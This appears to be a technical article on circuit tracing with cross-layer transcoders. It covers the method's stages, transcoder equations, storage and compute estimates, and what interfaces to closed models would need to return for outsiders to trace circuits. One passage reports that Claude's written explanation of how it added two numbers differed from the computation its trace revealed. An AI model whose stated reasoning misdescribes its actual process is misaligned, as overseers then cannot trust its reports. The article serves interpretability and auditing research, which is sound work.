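# What circuit tracing with cross-layer transcoders needs from a model, and whether a closed model's interface could supply it

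## How circuit tracing works and what access it presupposes

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrived at one particular output. A researcher picks a prompt and the next token (a word or word fragment) that the model predicted. The method then produces a graph of the intermediate steps from the prompt to the prediction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that later work builds on. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and applied the method to a small research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

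Circuit tracing is a method from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks into something a person can follow. A researcher using it has to read the numbers that pass between a model's layers, hold some of them fixed, differentiate through them and overwrite them. Anyone with sufficient hardware and a copy of the model's weights, the parameters it acquired in training, can do all of this. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send prompts and receive replies. Whether the owner could offer an interface that supports the whole procedure without handing over the weights depends on what the method needs from the model at each step.

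### Inside a transformer

The models in question are transformers, stacks of similar layers that predict the next token in a sequence. Circuit tracing relies on a description of transformers developed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

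Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, a contribution from layer 3 is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Researchers can therefore ask which earlier contributions a later layer responded to and how much each one affected it.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions through several heads that operate in parallel. Each head's computation splits into two circuits. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") computes the attention pattern, the weights that set how much each position draws on itself and on earlier positions. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what information the head copies from a position and how that information is written to the destination. For example, a head's QK circuit might give the position of "Dallas" a large weight, while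 its OV circuit determines which information about Dallas is carried over. McCormick (2025), revisiting this framework, suggests picturing the head as first computing what every token would contribute, then scaling those contributions by the attention weights.

The OV circuit is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the effects of separate inputs add up. The QK circuit is nonlinear, and a change at one position can shift the whole attention pattern.

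The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and projects the result back to the vector's original size. Elhage and colleagues had little success understanding MLPs and mostly studied toy models without them.

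The model also normalizes the residual stream vector before attention or an MLP reads it, dividing the vector by a normalization denominator computed from the vector itself. This dependence makes the step nonlinear too. So a transformer has nonlinearities in its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and its MLPs, and the rest of the path from embedding to logits is linear. Circuit tracing removes the MLP nonlinearity by replacing the MLPs, and removes the other two by freezing the attention patterns and denominators.

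### Neurons, dictionaries and transcoders

Most of an MLP's neurons are poor units for explaining it, because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and each neuron over many concepts. Neuron activations are also rarely exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell when a neuron is "on", as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer*, which presents a public software library for the method.

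A sparse dictionary is a separate network that researchers train to re-express these dense vectors. Its units are called features. There are often at least 32 times as many features as the vector has entries, and the training favours having only a few active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction in the model's activations that switches it on, and a decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the output. To find out what a feature represents, researchers run a large body of text through the model and look at the passages where the feature is most active. Often these passages share a recognisable theme and a person can give the feature a name such as "Texas", but often they have no clear theme.

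A dictionary's uses depend on what it has to reproduce. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations at one place in the model and reconstructs them. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts an MLP's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also predicts MLP outputs, but each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer 10 is therefore the sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to 10.

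An SAE describes a state of the model but does not show how an MLP turned one state into the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argued for transcoders on this basis in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). An SAE feature is typically a blend of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing its influence through an MLP means accounting for all of those neurons, and the strength of the connection varies with the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP. The direct connection between two transcoder features at the same position is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the trained vectors.

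Dunefsky and colleagues built a circuit-finding procedure on the existing idea of a transcoder, including a way to trace influence through the OV circuits of attention heads. They trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE, so the change of objective did not seem to make features less interpretable. In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues reported preliminary experiments with dictionaries that span several layers, including cross-layer transcoders, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They also suggested that attention could be treated as linear by conditioning on the attention pattern observed for a given prompt. The March 2025 method combines these elements.

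The cross-layer design shortens explanations. When a model strengthens the same concept over many layers, per-layer transcoders produce a chain of near-duplicate features. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step per-layer path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The average path length in the graph for a capital-analogy prompt fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. They acknowledge that if the original model does build up the concept step by step, the CLT hides this.

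Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are both still in use. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies per-layer transcoders to Gemma 3 4B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) proposes a better way to distribute active features across a CLT's layers.

### The method in five stages

Circuit tracing begins with training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which happens once per model. The CLT is trained on the model's MLP inputs and outputs, recorded at every layer over a large amount of text. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for their 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions gives what they call the replacement model. It only roughly copies the original, because small errors at one layer feed into the next and compound. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model,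 the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which were limited to those the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

In the next stage, the researcher runs the original model on one prompt and records the residual stream where each MLP reads it, the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. Applying the encoder vectors to the recorded residual stream shows which features are active. Few are active relative to the size of the dictionary, with an average of 88 per token for the largest 18-layer CLT and 235 for the largest Haiku CLT.

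The researcher uses these recordings to build the local replacement model, called "local" because it holds only for this prompt. It differs from the general replacement model in two ways. Attention patterns and normalization denominators are fixed at their recorded values, and the researcher adds an error term at every layer and position, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The error terms make the activations and logits match the original model's exactly, but they do so by construction, and nobody can interpret them. The construction is useful because the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds at which features become active, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms.

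Those contributions are the edges of the attribution graph, which the researcher computes in stage four. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. In the method Hanna and colleagues describe, one backward pass from a target node, with the nonlinear parts of the model treated as constants, gives the effect of every earlier node on that target. Repeating this for each target fills in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%.

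People must then interpret what remains by labeling features and grouping those with similar roles into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this took a few hours per graph, even for prompts of only tens of words.

The last stage tests the graph against the original model. This is needed because the graph describes the local replacement model, which can produce all the same numbers as the original on one prompt but compute them differently. The researcher suppresses or strengthens a group of features while running the original model, then checks whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

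### An example: from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have seen similar sentences often enough in training to complete this one from memory, and the output would be the same either way.

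The graph showed both routes. Features for "Dallas" promoted features for "Texas". Features for "capital" promoted a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital", because it raises the probability of capital cities in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly promoted "say Austin". A second, more direct path linked Dallas to Austin.

The researchers fixed the groups and labels before measuring anything, then tested the chain by inhibiting one group at a time in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When "say a capital" was suppressed, the model's continuation was not a capital.

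In the most persuasive test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped features between two prompts. They traced a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found California features in the role that Texas features had played. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the answer came only from a memorised sentence about Dallas. In other swaps, when the substitute wasn't a US state, the injected features sometimes had to be considerably stronger before the output changed.

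This is one of the method's successes, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to present successful cases. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases covered only a small part of what the model was doing.

### The access primitives

The five stages require an interface to let a researcher perform a few basic operations, or access primitives. Reading means obtaining internal values from a run: residual stream vectors, MLP outputs, attention patterns, and normalization denominators. Writing means setting such a value during a run and letting the model continue from there. A backward pass computes how the value along a chosen direction at one place in the model depends on every earlier activation. Circuit tracing needs a modified backward pass with stop-gradients, which are instructions to treat certain values as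 constants.

Access to the weights differs from these operations because someone who has the weights and the hardware can perform all of them without asking anyone. Remote execution is a way to provide the operations by running the researcher's code on the machine that holds the model and returning only chosen results. Hanna and colleagues planned to offer circuit tracing this way through NDIF, a public computing cluster for research on model internals, though for open models rather than closed ones.

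| Stage | What the researcher does with the model | Primitives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train the transcoder | Runs it over a large body of text and records MLP inputs and outputs | Read |
| 2. Run the prompt | Runs it once and records activations, attention patterns and denominators | Read |
| 3. Build the local replacement model | Computes the error terms and fixes the recorded values as constants | Read, plus a means of holding values constant |
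| 4. Compute and prune the graph | Runs one backward pass per target node; pruning needs only the finished graph | Backward pass with stop-gradients, or weights |
| 5. Test by intervention | Changes feature activations during new runs and observes the effects | Write and read |

The table lists the weights only in stage four, as an alternative. A researcher with the recorded attention patterns and the model's OV matrices could multiply out the linear paths between two features directly, but the backward pass does the same calculation more efficiently. A closed model's owner could in principle supply everything in the right-hand column without releasing the weights.

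### What a closed model's interface returns

Ordinary commercial interfaces supply almost none of the access that circuit tracing needs. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the most powerful models run on their providers' own machines, and that a user who submits an input sees the output and sometimes its probability. According to *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's main interface, a request returns text, and the caller can also ask for log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to output tokens. The caller can't request internal activations. According to Anthropic's *Messages*, the corresponding page for Claude, a reply consists of text, written-out thinking and tool use, and the request parameters don't include log probabilities.

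A model's written-out thinking can't substitute for a trace, because it is more output text and can differ from the computation that produced the answer. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one, but Anthropic's trace showed one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that computed its last digit.

Even output probabilities have become harder to get. On Google's developer forum, a user asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. The user learned that this was intended for the whole 3.X series. On OpenAI's forum, users reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that several GPT-5-series models still returned the probability of the chosen token but often returned an error when asked for the probabilities of the alternatives.

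*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations typically have black-box access, which means evaluators can query a model and observe its outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from grey-box access, which opens up some internals, and white-box access, which opens up all of them. These labels are too coarse for circuit tracing. The grey-box category includes both log probabilities and hidden activations, but a researcher can begin stage one with activations and not with log probabilities alone.

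This is why public circuit tracing has used models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) reports that the tools the company released in May 2025 came with examples on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Hanna and colleagues tested their library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku came from Anthropic, which owns the model. With output probabilities alone, an outsider could at most measure how a prediction shifts at the end of stage five, but could not make the internal change that is supposed to shift it.

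## Recording MLP inputs and outputs at every layer

Training the cross-layer transcoder requires far more data from the model than any other stage of circuit tracing. The researcher has to record the input and output of the MLP at every layer, because the equations that define the transcoder use both.

### The equations

At one token position, let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream vector that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, and let $y^{\ell}$ be that MLP's output. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues trained, an encoder first turns $x^{\ell}$ into a list of feature activations:

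$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}$ is one feature's encoder vector, so the multiplication measures how strongly the residual stream points in each feature's direction. JumpReLU keeps each value that exceeds its feature's threshold and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the vectors.

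The reconstruction of an MLP's output then adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers contribute to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In a 26-layer model, a feature at layer 3 has 24 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 26. The whole transcoder has 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for a set of per-layer transcoders.

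Training minimises the sum of two terms, a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \right\rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about as much to the penalty as a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates a count of the active features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, and $c$ sets how soon the tanh levels off. Without the decoder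 length in the formula, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

### What has to come from the model

In these formulas, only $x^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$ come from the language model. The encoder and decoder matrices belong to the transcoder, and the researcher can keep them on separate machines from the language model.

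The recordings have to include every layer for each token, because the error at layer 26 depends on features at every layer from 1 to 26. One training example therefore consists of the inputs and outputs of all the MLPs for the same token in the same context. Someone training per-layer transcoders could instead record layer 5 one week and layer 6 the next, on different text. If an interface left out some layers, a CLT could not replace those layers' MLPs, and the graph could not show any influence that passed through them.

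Training a transcoder requires only reading the model's MLP inputs and outputs, because the derivatives of the loss run through the transcoder's own matrices and stop at the recorded vectors. An optional refinement, end-to-end fine-tuning, also needs a backward pass through the language model. Researchers insert the reconstructions into the running model and adjust the dictionary so that the model's predictions change as little as possible. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a few of the dictionaries it released for Google's Gemma 3 models. The refinement may not be worthwhile for circuit tracing. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025), a joint review by researchers from several organisations, reports a trial on a variant of per-layer transcoders for the small model GPT-2. Fine-tuning brought the replacement model's predictions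 closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. That score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features alone, rather than originating in an error term.

The interface also has to specify exactly where it records. Ameisen and colleagues define $x^{\ell}$ as the residual stream, while McDougall and colleagues give their transcoders the vector just after the model has normalized it for the MLP. A researcher can calculate the normalized vector from the unnormalized one, apart from some fixed scaling factors that the encoder can learn. The reverse is impossible because normalization discards the vector's length.

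The researcher should also be able to choose the text fed to the model. Anthropic trained the CLT for its 18-layer model on the kind of text used in pretraining, and added fine-tuning data when training the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An outsider doesn't have a closed model's training data, but public text seems to be adequate. *Cross-Layer TopK* recorded Qwen3-8B-Base on the open Olmo 3 corpus, mixing ordinary text, written-out reasoning and instruction-following in a ratio of 5:2:1. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took public collections of user prompts and had the models write the replies.

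Finally, the model has to stay the same, because a transcoder imitates one particular set of weights, and companies update or retire their commercial models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), an earlier set of dictionaries for Gemma 2, tested a change of this kind by applying SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version. Inserting their reconstructions worsened the chat model's predictions only slightly more than inserting those of SAEs trained on the chat model, although a direct measure of reconstruction accuracy was less favourable. A CLT might therefore remain usable after a minor update, but the SAE test covered one layer at a time, and a CLT's errors compound across layers.

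### How much data

According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report on the model family, the 2B model has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. Recording the MLP input and output at every layer, with two bytes per number, takes 26 × 2,304 × 2 × 2 bytes, or about 240 kilobytes per token. One billion tokens take about 240 terabytes. To trace a single 64-token prompt, a researcher needs the MLP recordings for only that prompt, which take about 15 megabytes.

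Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath put the storage for one billion tokens from all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model at more than 130 terabytes. This supports the arithmetic above, which gives 131 terabytes for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

A billion tokens is a modest amount for training a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model and about 16 billion for their largest on Haiku. *Cross-Layer TopK* used 3.2 billion for Qwen3-8B, because the reconstruction error had stopped improving by then. At the low end, *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, used 300 million for Llama 3.2 1B. The table lists published token counts and the storage they imply at two bytes per number. The counts for the two Gemma models come from cost estimates by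 Ameisen and colleagues.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per vector | Data per token | Training tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 131 kB | 300 million | 39 TB |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 240 kB | 1 billion | 240 TB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 602 kB | 3 billion | 1.8 PB |

Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions. If Haiku produced as much data per token as Gemma 2 9B, 16 billion tokens would produce nearly 10 petabytes.

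### How much computation

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100. Training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. On a machine with eight H100s, that is a little over a day for the smaller model and 20 days for the larger.

These numbers are high because the transcoder is much bigger than the model it imitates. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, each feature has one encoder vector and an average of 13.5 decoder vectors, all with 2,304 entries. Two million features therefore have about 67 billion parameters, compared with 2.6 billion in the model. Running the model to produce the recordings takes roughly 1% as much computation as training the transcoder.

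A CLT's size grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation, unless the software skips inactive features. McDougall and colleagues used such software, and their computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They still released CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, but released per-layer transcoders for all five sizes up to 27 billion. *Cross-Layer TopK* also gives the cost of each run as the reason for not going beyond 8 billion parameters.

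Anthropic's estimates assume code that reaches half of the chip's peak speed, and outsiders may need several times as long. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, comes close to reproducing those estimates. At the same efficiency, it gives about 20 H100 hours for the run in which Draye and colleagues trained about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B. That run took 136 H100 hours (17 hours on eight H100s).

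Some of the difficulty comes from traffic between chips. A large CLT doesn't fit on one chip, so Ameisen and colleagues divided the features among many. Each chip calculates what its features contribute to every layer's output, and the chips then add their partial results. For the same amount of arithmetic per chip, a CLT needs more network bandwidth than per-layer transcoders, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model. *Cross-Layer TopK* reduced the traffic by sending only the active features between chips. Together with a faster decoder, this made each training step 2.9 times as fast. None of this traffic involves the language model, so whoever trains the transcoder would have to handle it, and it would not affect the interface.

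### Shuffling, storing and streaming

Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to have similar activations, so a training batch (the examples used for one update of the transcoder) from a single passage would be unrepresentative. Researchers therefore usually mix tokens from many documents. When they shuffle the tokens, they keep each token's vectors together, which for Gemma 2 2B means 52 vectors per token.

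Researchers disagree about how much shuffling matters. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs performed significantly worse without it. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues found that leaving it out made training less stable but hardly affected the final result, and they suggest that large batches may make up for its absence. They tested small open models, which may explain some of the difference.

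A partial shuffle is probably sufficient, and it needs little storage. *Cross-Layer TopK* keeps a buffer of 163,840 tokens, taking at most 512 random tokens from each text sequence. It draws each batch at random from the buffer and refills it before drawing the next. For Gemma 2 2B, a buffer of that size would take up about 39 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server.

With a buffer like this, the software never has to write the recordings to disk. The language model runs alongside the training, and the software discards each token after use. The library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has no buffer and computes each layer's activations as they are needed. It doesn't shuffle the activations, but its code is simpler and it uses less memory.

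With streaming, however, the language model has to run again for every training attempt, and a good CLT usually takes several. With the JumpReLU recipe, researchers can't predict from $\lambda$ how many features will be active, so they repeat training with different values of $\lambda$. *Cross-Layer TopK* avoids this search by fixing the number of active features in advance.

Stored recordings can be reused for any number of training attempts. Lieberum and colleagues, who trained hundreds of dictionaries, saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Ameisen and colleagues also stored their activations.

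For a closed model, the choice between storing and streaming determines what kind of connection an outside researcher needs. Storing requires one enormous export, after which the researcher doesn't need the model again until labelling and tracing begin. Streaming spreads the transfer over the whole training run, but the connection has to keep up with the chips. Training the Gemma 2 2B transcoder in 26 hours on eight H100s requires the recordings to arrive at about 2.5 gigabytes per second. A one-gigabit connection would take 22 days to deliver the same data. Cloud companies also charge heavily for moving data out, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores a full set of recordings in the cloud has to train there too. Training the transcoder on the model owner's machines would avoid the transfer.

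### Compressing the recordings

CLT-Forge, the library by Draye and colleagues, saves space by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16. It rescales each layer's values to fit the 256 levels that 8 bits allow and saves the scaling factor with the data. The files are then compressed further with the user's choice of LZ4, which is fast, or zstd, which is slower but makes smaller files.

With zstd, the recordings shrank by up to a factor of 3.6, and the recorded values had an error of 12.5%. That error is smaller than the transcoders' own, because the CLTs that Draye and colleagues trained explain only 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Compression would do more harm in later stages, but these recordings are used only to train the dictionary. A researcher tracing a prompt would make a new recording at full precision.

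Draye and colleagues report that compression cut the storage for their 300-million-token run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The 20-terabyte figure is hard to reconcile with the model's size, since storing two 16-bit vectors per layer for each token would take 39 terabytes. Compressing that 3.6-fold would reduce it to about 11. The same ratio would reduce Gemma 2 2B's 240 terabytes to about 67, which is still a lot of data to transfer.

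### If the interface returns only the residual stream between layers

An owner might prefer a simpler interface that returns the residual stream only at the boundaries between layers. This would halve the data, and it might seem sufficient because every layer adds to the residual stream, so subtracting one boundary vector from the next gives exactly what the layer added.

The trouble is that a layer adds two things. Let $r^{\ell}$ be the residual stream on entering layer $\ell$, and $t^{\ell}$ the output of attention. Then:

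$$x^{\ell} = r^{\ell} + t^{\ell}$$

$$r^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + y^{\ell}$$

The interface supplies $r^{\ell}$ and $r^{\ell+1}$. Their difference is $t^{\ell} + y^{\ell}$, the sum of the attention output and the MLP output. Countless pairs of vectors have the same sum, so the researcher can't recover the training target $y^{\ell}$. The researcher also can't recover the transcoder's input $x^{\ell}$, because it includes $t^{\ell}$.

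Training a dictionary to predict the combined update from $r^{\ell}$ fails because a transcoder reads one token position at a time, while attention brings in information from other positions. In the prompt about the state containing Dallas, attention carries information about Dallas to later positions. A dictionary that reads only a later position, before that information arrives, cannot predict it. Even if its prediction from context happened to be correct, the resulting graph would hide the transfer between positions that it is supposed to show.

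One more recording point in each layer, between attention and the MLP, would work. It would give $x^{\ell}$ directly, and subtracting that from $r^{\ell+1}$ would give $y^{\ell}$. But this again requires two vectors per layer, so it saves nothing. The subtraction also loses some precision. Lieberum and colleagues point out that an MLP's output is typically a small fraction of the residual stream, and in the 16-bit format that models commonly use, rounding can shift each number by up to 0.4%. If the output is a twentieth of the size of the residual stream, the rounding error can be several per cent of the output. It would be better for the interface to return the MLP output itself.

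Residual stream vectors from the layer boundaries are enough to train SAEs and crosscoders (multi-layer dictionaries), which describe the model's state at each depth. But these vectors don't provide the MLP input-output pairs needed to train a transcoder.

### Normalized outputs and mixture-of-experts layers

In some models, the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ is ambiguous. Gemma 2, for example, normalizes each MLP's input and then normalizes its output before adding it to the residual stream, so $y^{\ell}$ could be the vector before or after the second normalization.

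The normalized version is usually the more convenient target because the model adds it directly to the residual stream, so a feature's decoder vectors describe its contribution directly. Lieberum and colleagues trained their MLP-output SAEs on this version. If a researcher trains on the earlier version, the second normalization comes between the features and the residual stream, and the researcher must record its denominator and hold that fixed as well. Subtracting residual stream vectors can only recover the normalized version, because normalization removes the original length. If an interface offers "the MLP output" without specifying the version, a researcher could build graphs with wrongly scaled edges.

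Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token and combines their outputs in a weighted sum. This sum can serve as $y^{\ell}$, so the researcher doesn't need each expert's output separately. It is also easy to find in the software. In the open-source library EasyDeL's implementation of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, the expert layer returns the combined output along with the router's scores.

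The documentation for the library by Hanna and colleagues lists a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, so training one on a mixture-of-experts model is possible. The documentation gives no accuracy figures. Training may be harder for such a model because the transcoder has to reproduce the router's selection of experts as well as the experts' calculations, and a small change in the input can send a token to different experts. The resulting graph would also not show which experts were active unless the researcher also recorded the router's scores.

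### Finding out what the features represent

A newly trained CLT has millions of unlabeled features. To find the passages people use to label them, the researcher needs a second large set of recordings to run through the trained encoder.

Labelling needs less data than training because it takes less text and the encoder uses only the MLP inputs. CLT-Forge divides the features among several workers, passes around 10 million tokens through each, and keeps only a running list of the strongest examples for every feature. For Gemma 2 2B, the inputs for 10 million tokens come to about 1.2 terabytes, compared with 240 terabytes for training. Stored training data could also be used for labelling if the researcher recorded which token each vector came from. Without that record, nobody can look up the text surrounding a vector after the data has been shuffled.

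Rare features set a lower limit on how much text must be recorded. A feature active on one token in a million will appear about ten times in 10 million tokens, which is barely enough to see a pattern. Closed models are mostly larger than the open models in these experiments, and dictionaries trained on them would probably contain more rare features.

Examples aren't always enough to label a feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that the easiest features to label were those in early layers that respond to particular words and those in late layers that promote particular next tokens. For the late-layer features, and for the more abstract features in the middle layers, they also looked at which output tokens a feature directly promotes or suppresses. Calculating this requires the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits, or an interface that applies that matrix to a vector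 the researcher chooses. This is a small addition to the recordings, but an owner who planned only for MLP inputs and outputs would miss it.

Language models can label features, which matters when there are millions of them. McDougall and colleagues tested such labels by having a model describe a feature from examples, then use the description to identify which passages in a mixed list activate the feature. Rarely active features tended to score somewhat better than frequently active ones. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also found that imperfect labels could still reveal significant structure in their graphs.

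## Holding attention patterns and normalization fixed

A trained transcoder shows which features are active on a prompt. To draw the edges between them, the researcher also needs a number for how strongly each feature affects each later one. The original model has no single number for this, because a feature's effect depends on how active it is and on the rest of the prompt.

### Why influence varies in the original model

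This example uses invented numbers for the prompt about the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3, and one attention head carries its contribution to a "Texas" feature at a later token. Through the head's OV circuit, each unit of activation contributes 0.5 to the "Texas" feature before attention weighting. The attention weight from the later token to the "Dallas" feature's token is 0.4, so the contribution is 3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6.

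Doubling the "Dallas" activation would double the contribution to 1.2 if the attention weight stayed at 0.4. But the head's QK circuit reads the same residual stream, so a stronger "Dallas" feature may attract more attention. If the weight rose to 0.7, the contribution would be 2.1. The weights over all positions sum to 1, so the other positions' share would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the head would copy about half as much from them, including from features unrelated to Dallas.

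Normalization has a similar side effect. A feature that adds a long vector to the residual stream raises the denominator used in normalization, which shrinks everything else the next layer receives at that position.

The MLPs are nonlinear too, but transcoder features replace them. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the fixed connections between these features assume particular attention patterns, so the researcher still has to freeze the patterns, along with the normalization denominators.

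### What becomes linear

With all of this in place, the following equation holds for every feature $t$ on the prompt:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the feature's preactivation, its input before the threshold is applied. The sum runs over all earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. For each of these, $a_s$ is the activation (1 for embeddings and error terms) and $w_{s \to t}$ is a constant. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is one edge of the attribution graph. If the transcoder's encoder has a bias, it adds a constant term.

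The constant $w_{s \to t}$ collects every route from one feature to the other. For a route through a single head $h$, from position $j$ to position $i$, it contains the term

$$\frac{A^{h}_{ij}}{n_j}\; e_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s$$

where $d_s$ is the earlier feature's decoder vector, $e_t$ is the later feature's encoder vector, $W_{OV}^{h}$ is the head's OV matrix, $A^{h}_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $n_j$ is the normalization denominator. Without freezing, $A^{h}_{ij}$ and $n_j$ would themselves depend on $a_s$. Longer routes pass through several heads in succession and multiply more such factors. A backward pass adds up all the routes at once.

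Ameisen and colleagues point out that the linearity applies to a feature's preactivation. The activation isn't linear, because if a feature has a threshold of 1 and its preactivation falls from 1.2 to 0.9, its activation drops from 1.2 to zero. Each edge gives only a direct effect. The total effect of changing a feature also includes its effects through other features, and it isn't linear because the change can push those features across their thresholds.

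The constants also apply to only one prompt, because the same two features would have a different $w_{s \to t}$ under another prompt's attention patterns. Apart from normalization, only the part from paths that stay at one position and pass through no attention head is the same everywhere. Ameisen and colleagues call this part the virtual weight, which is the inner product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between.

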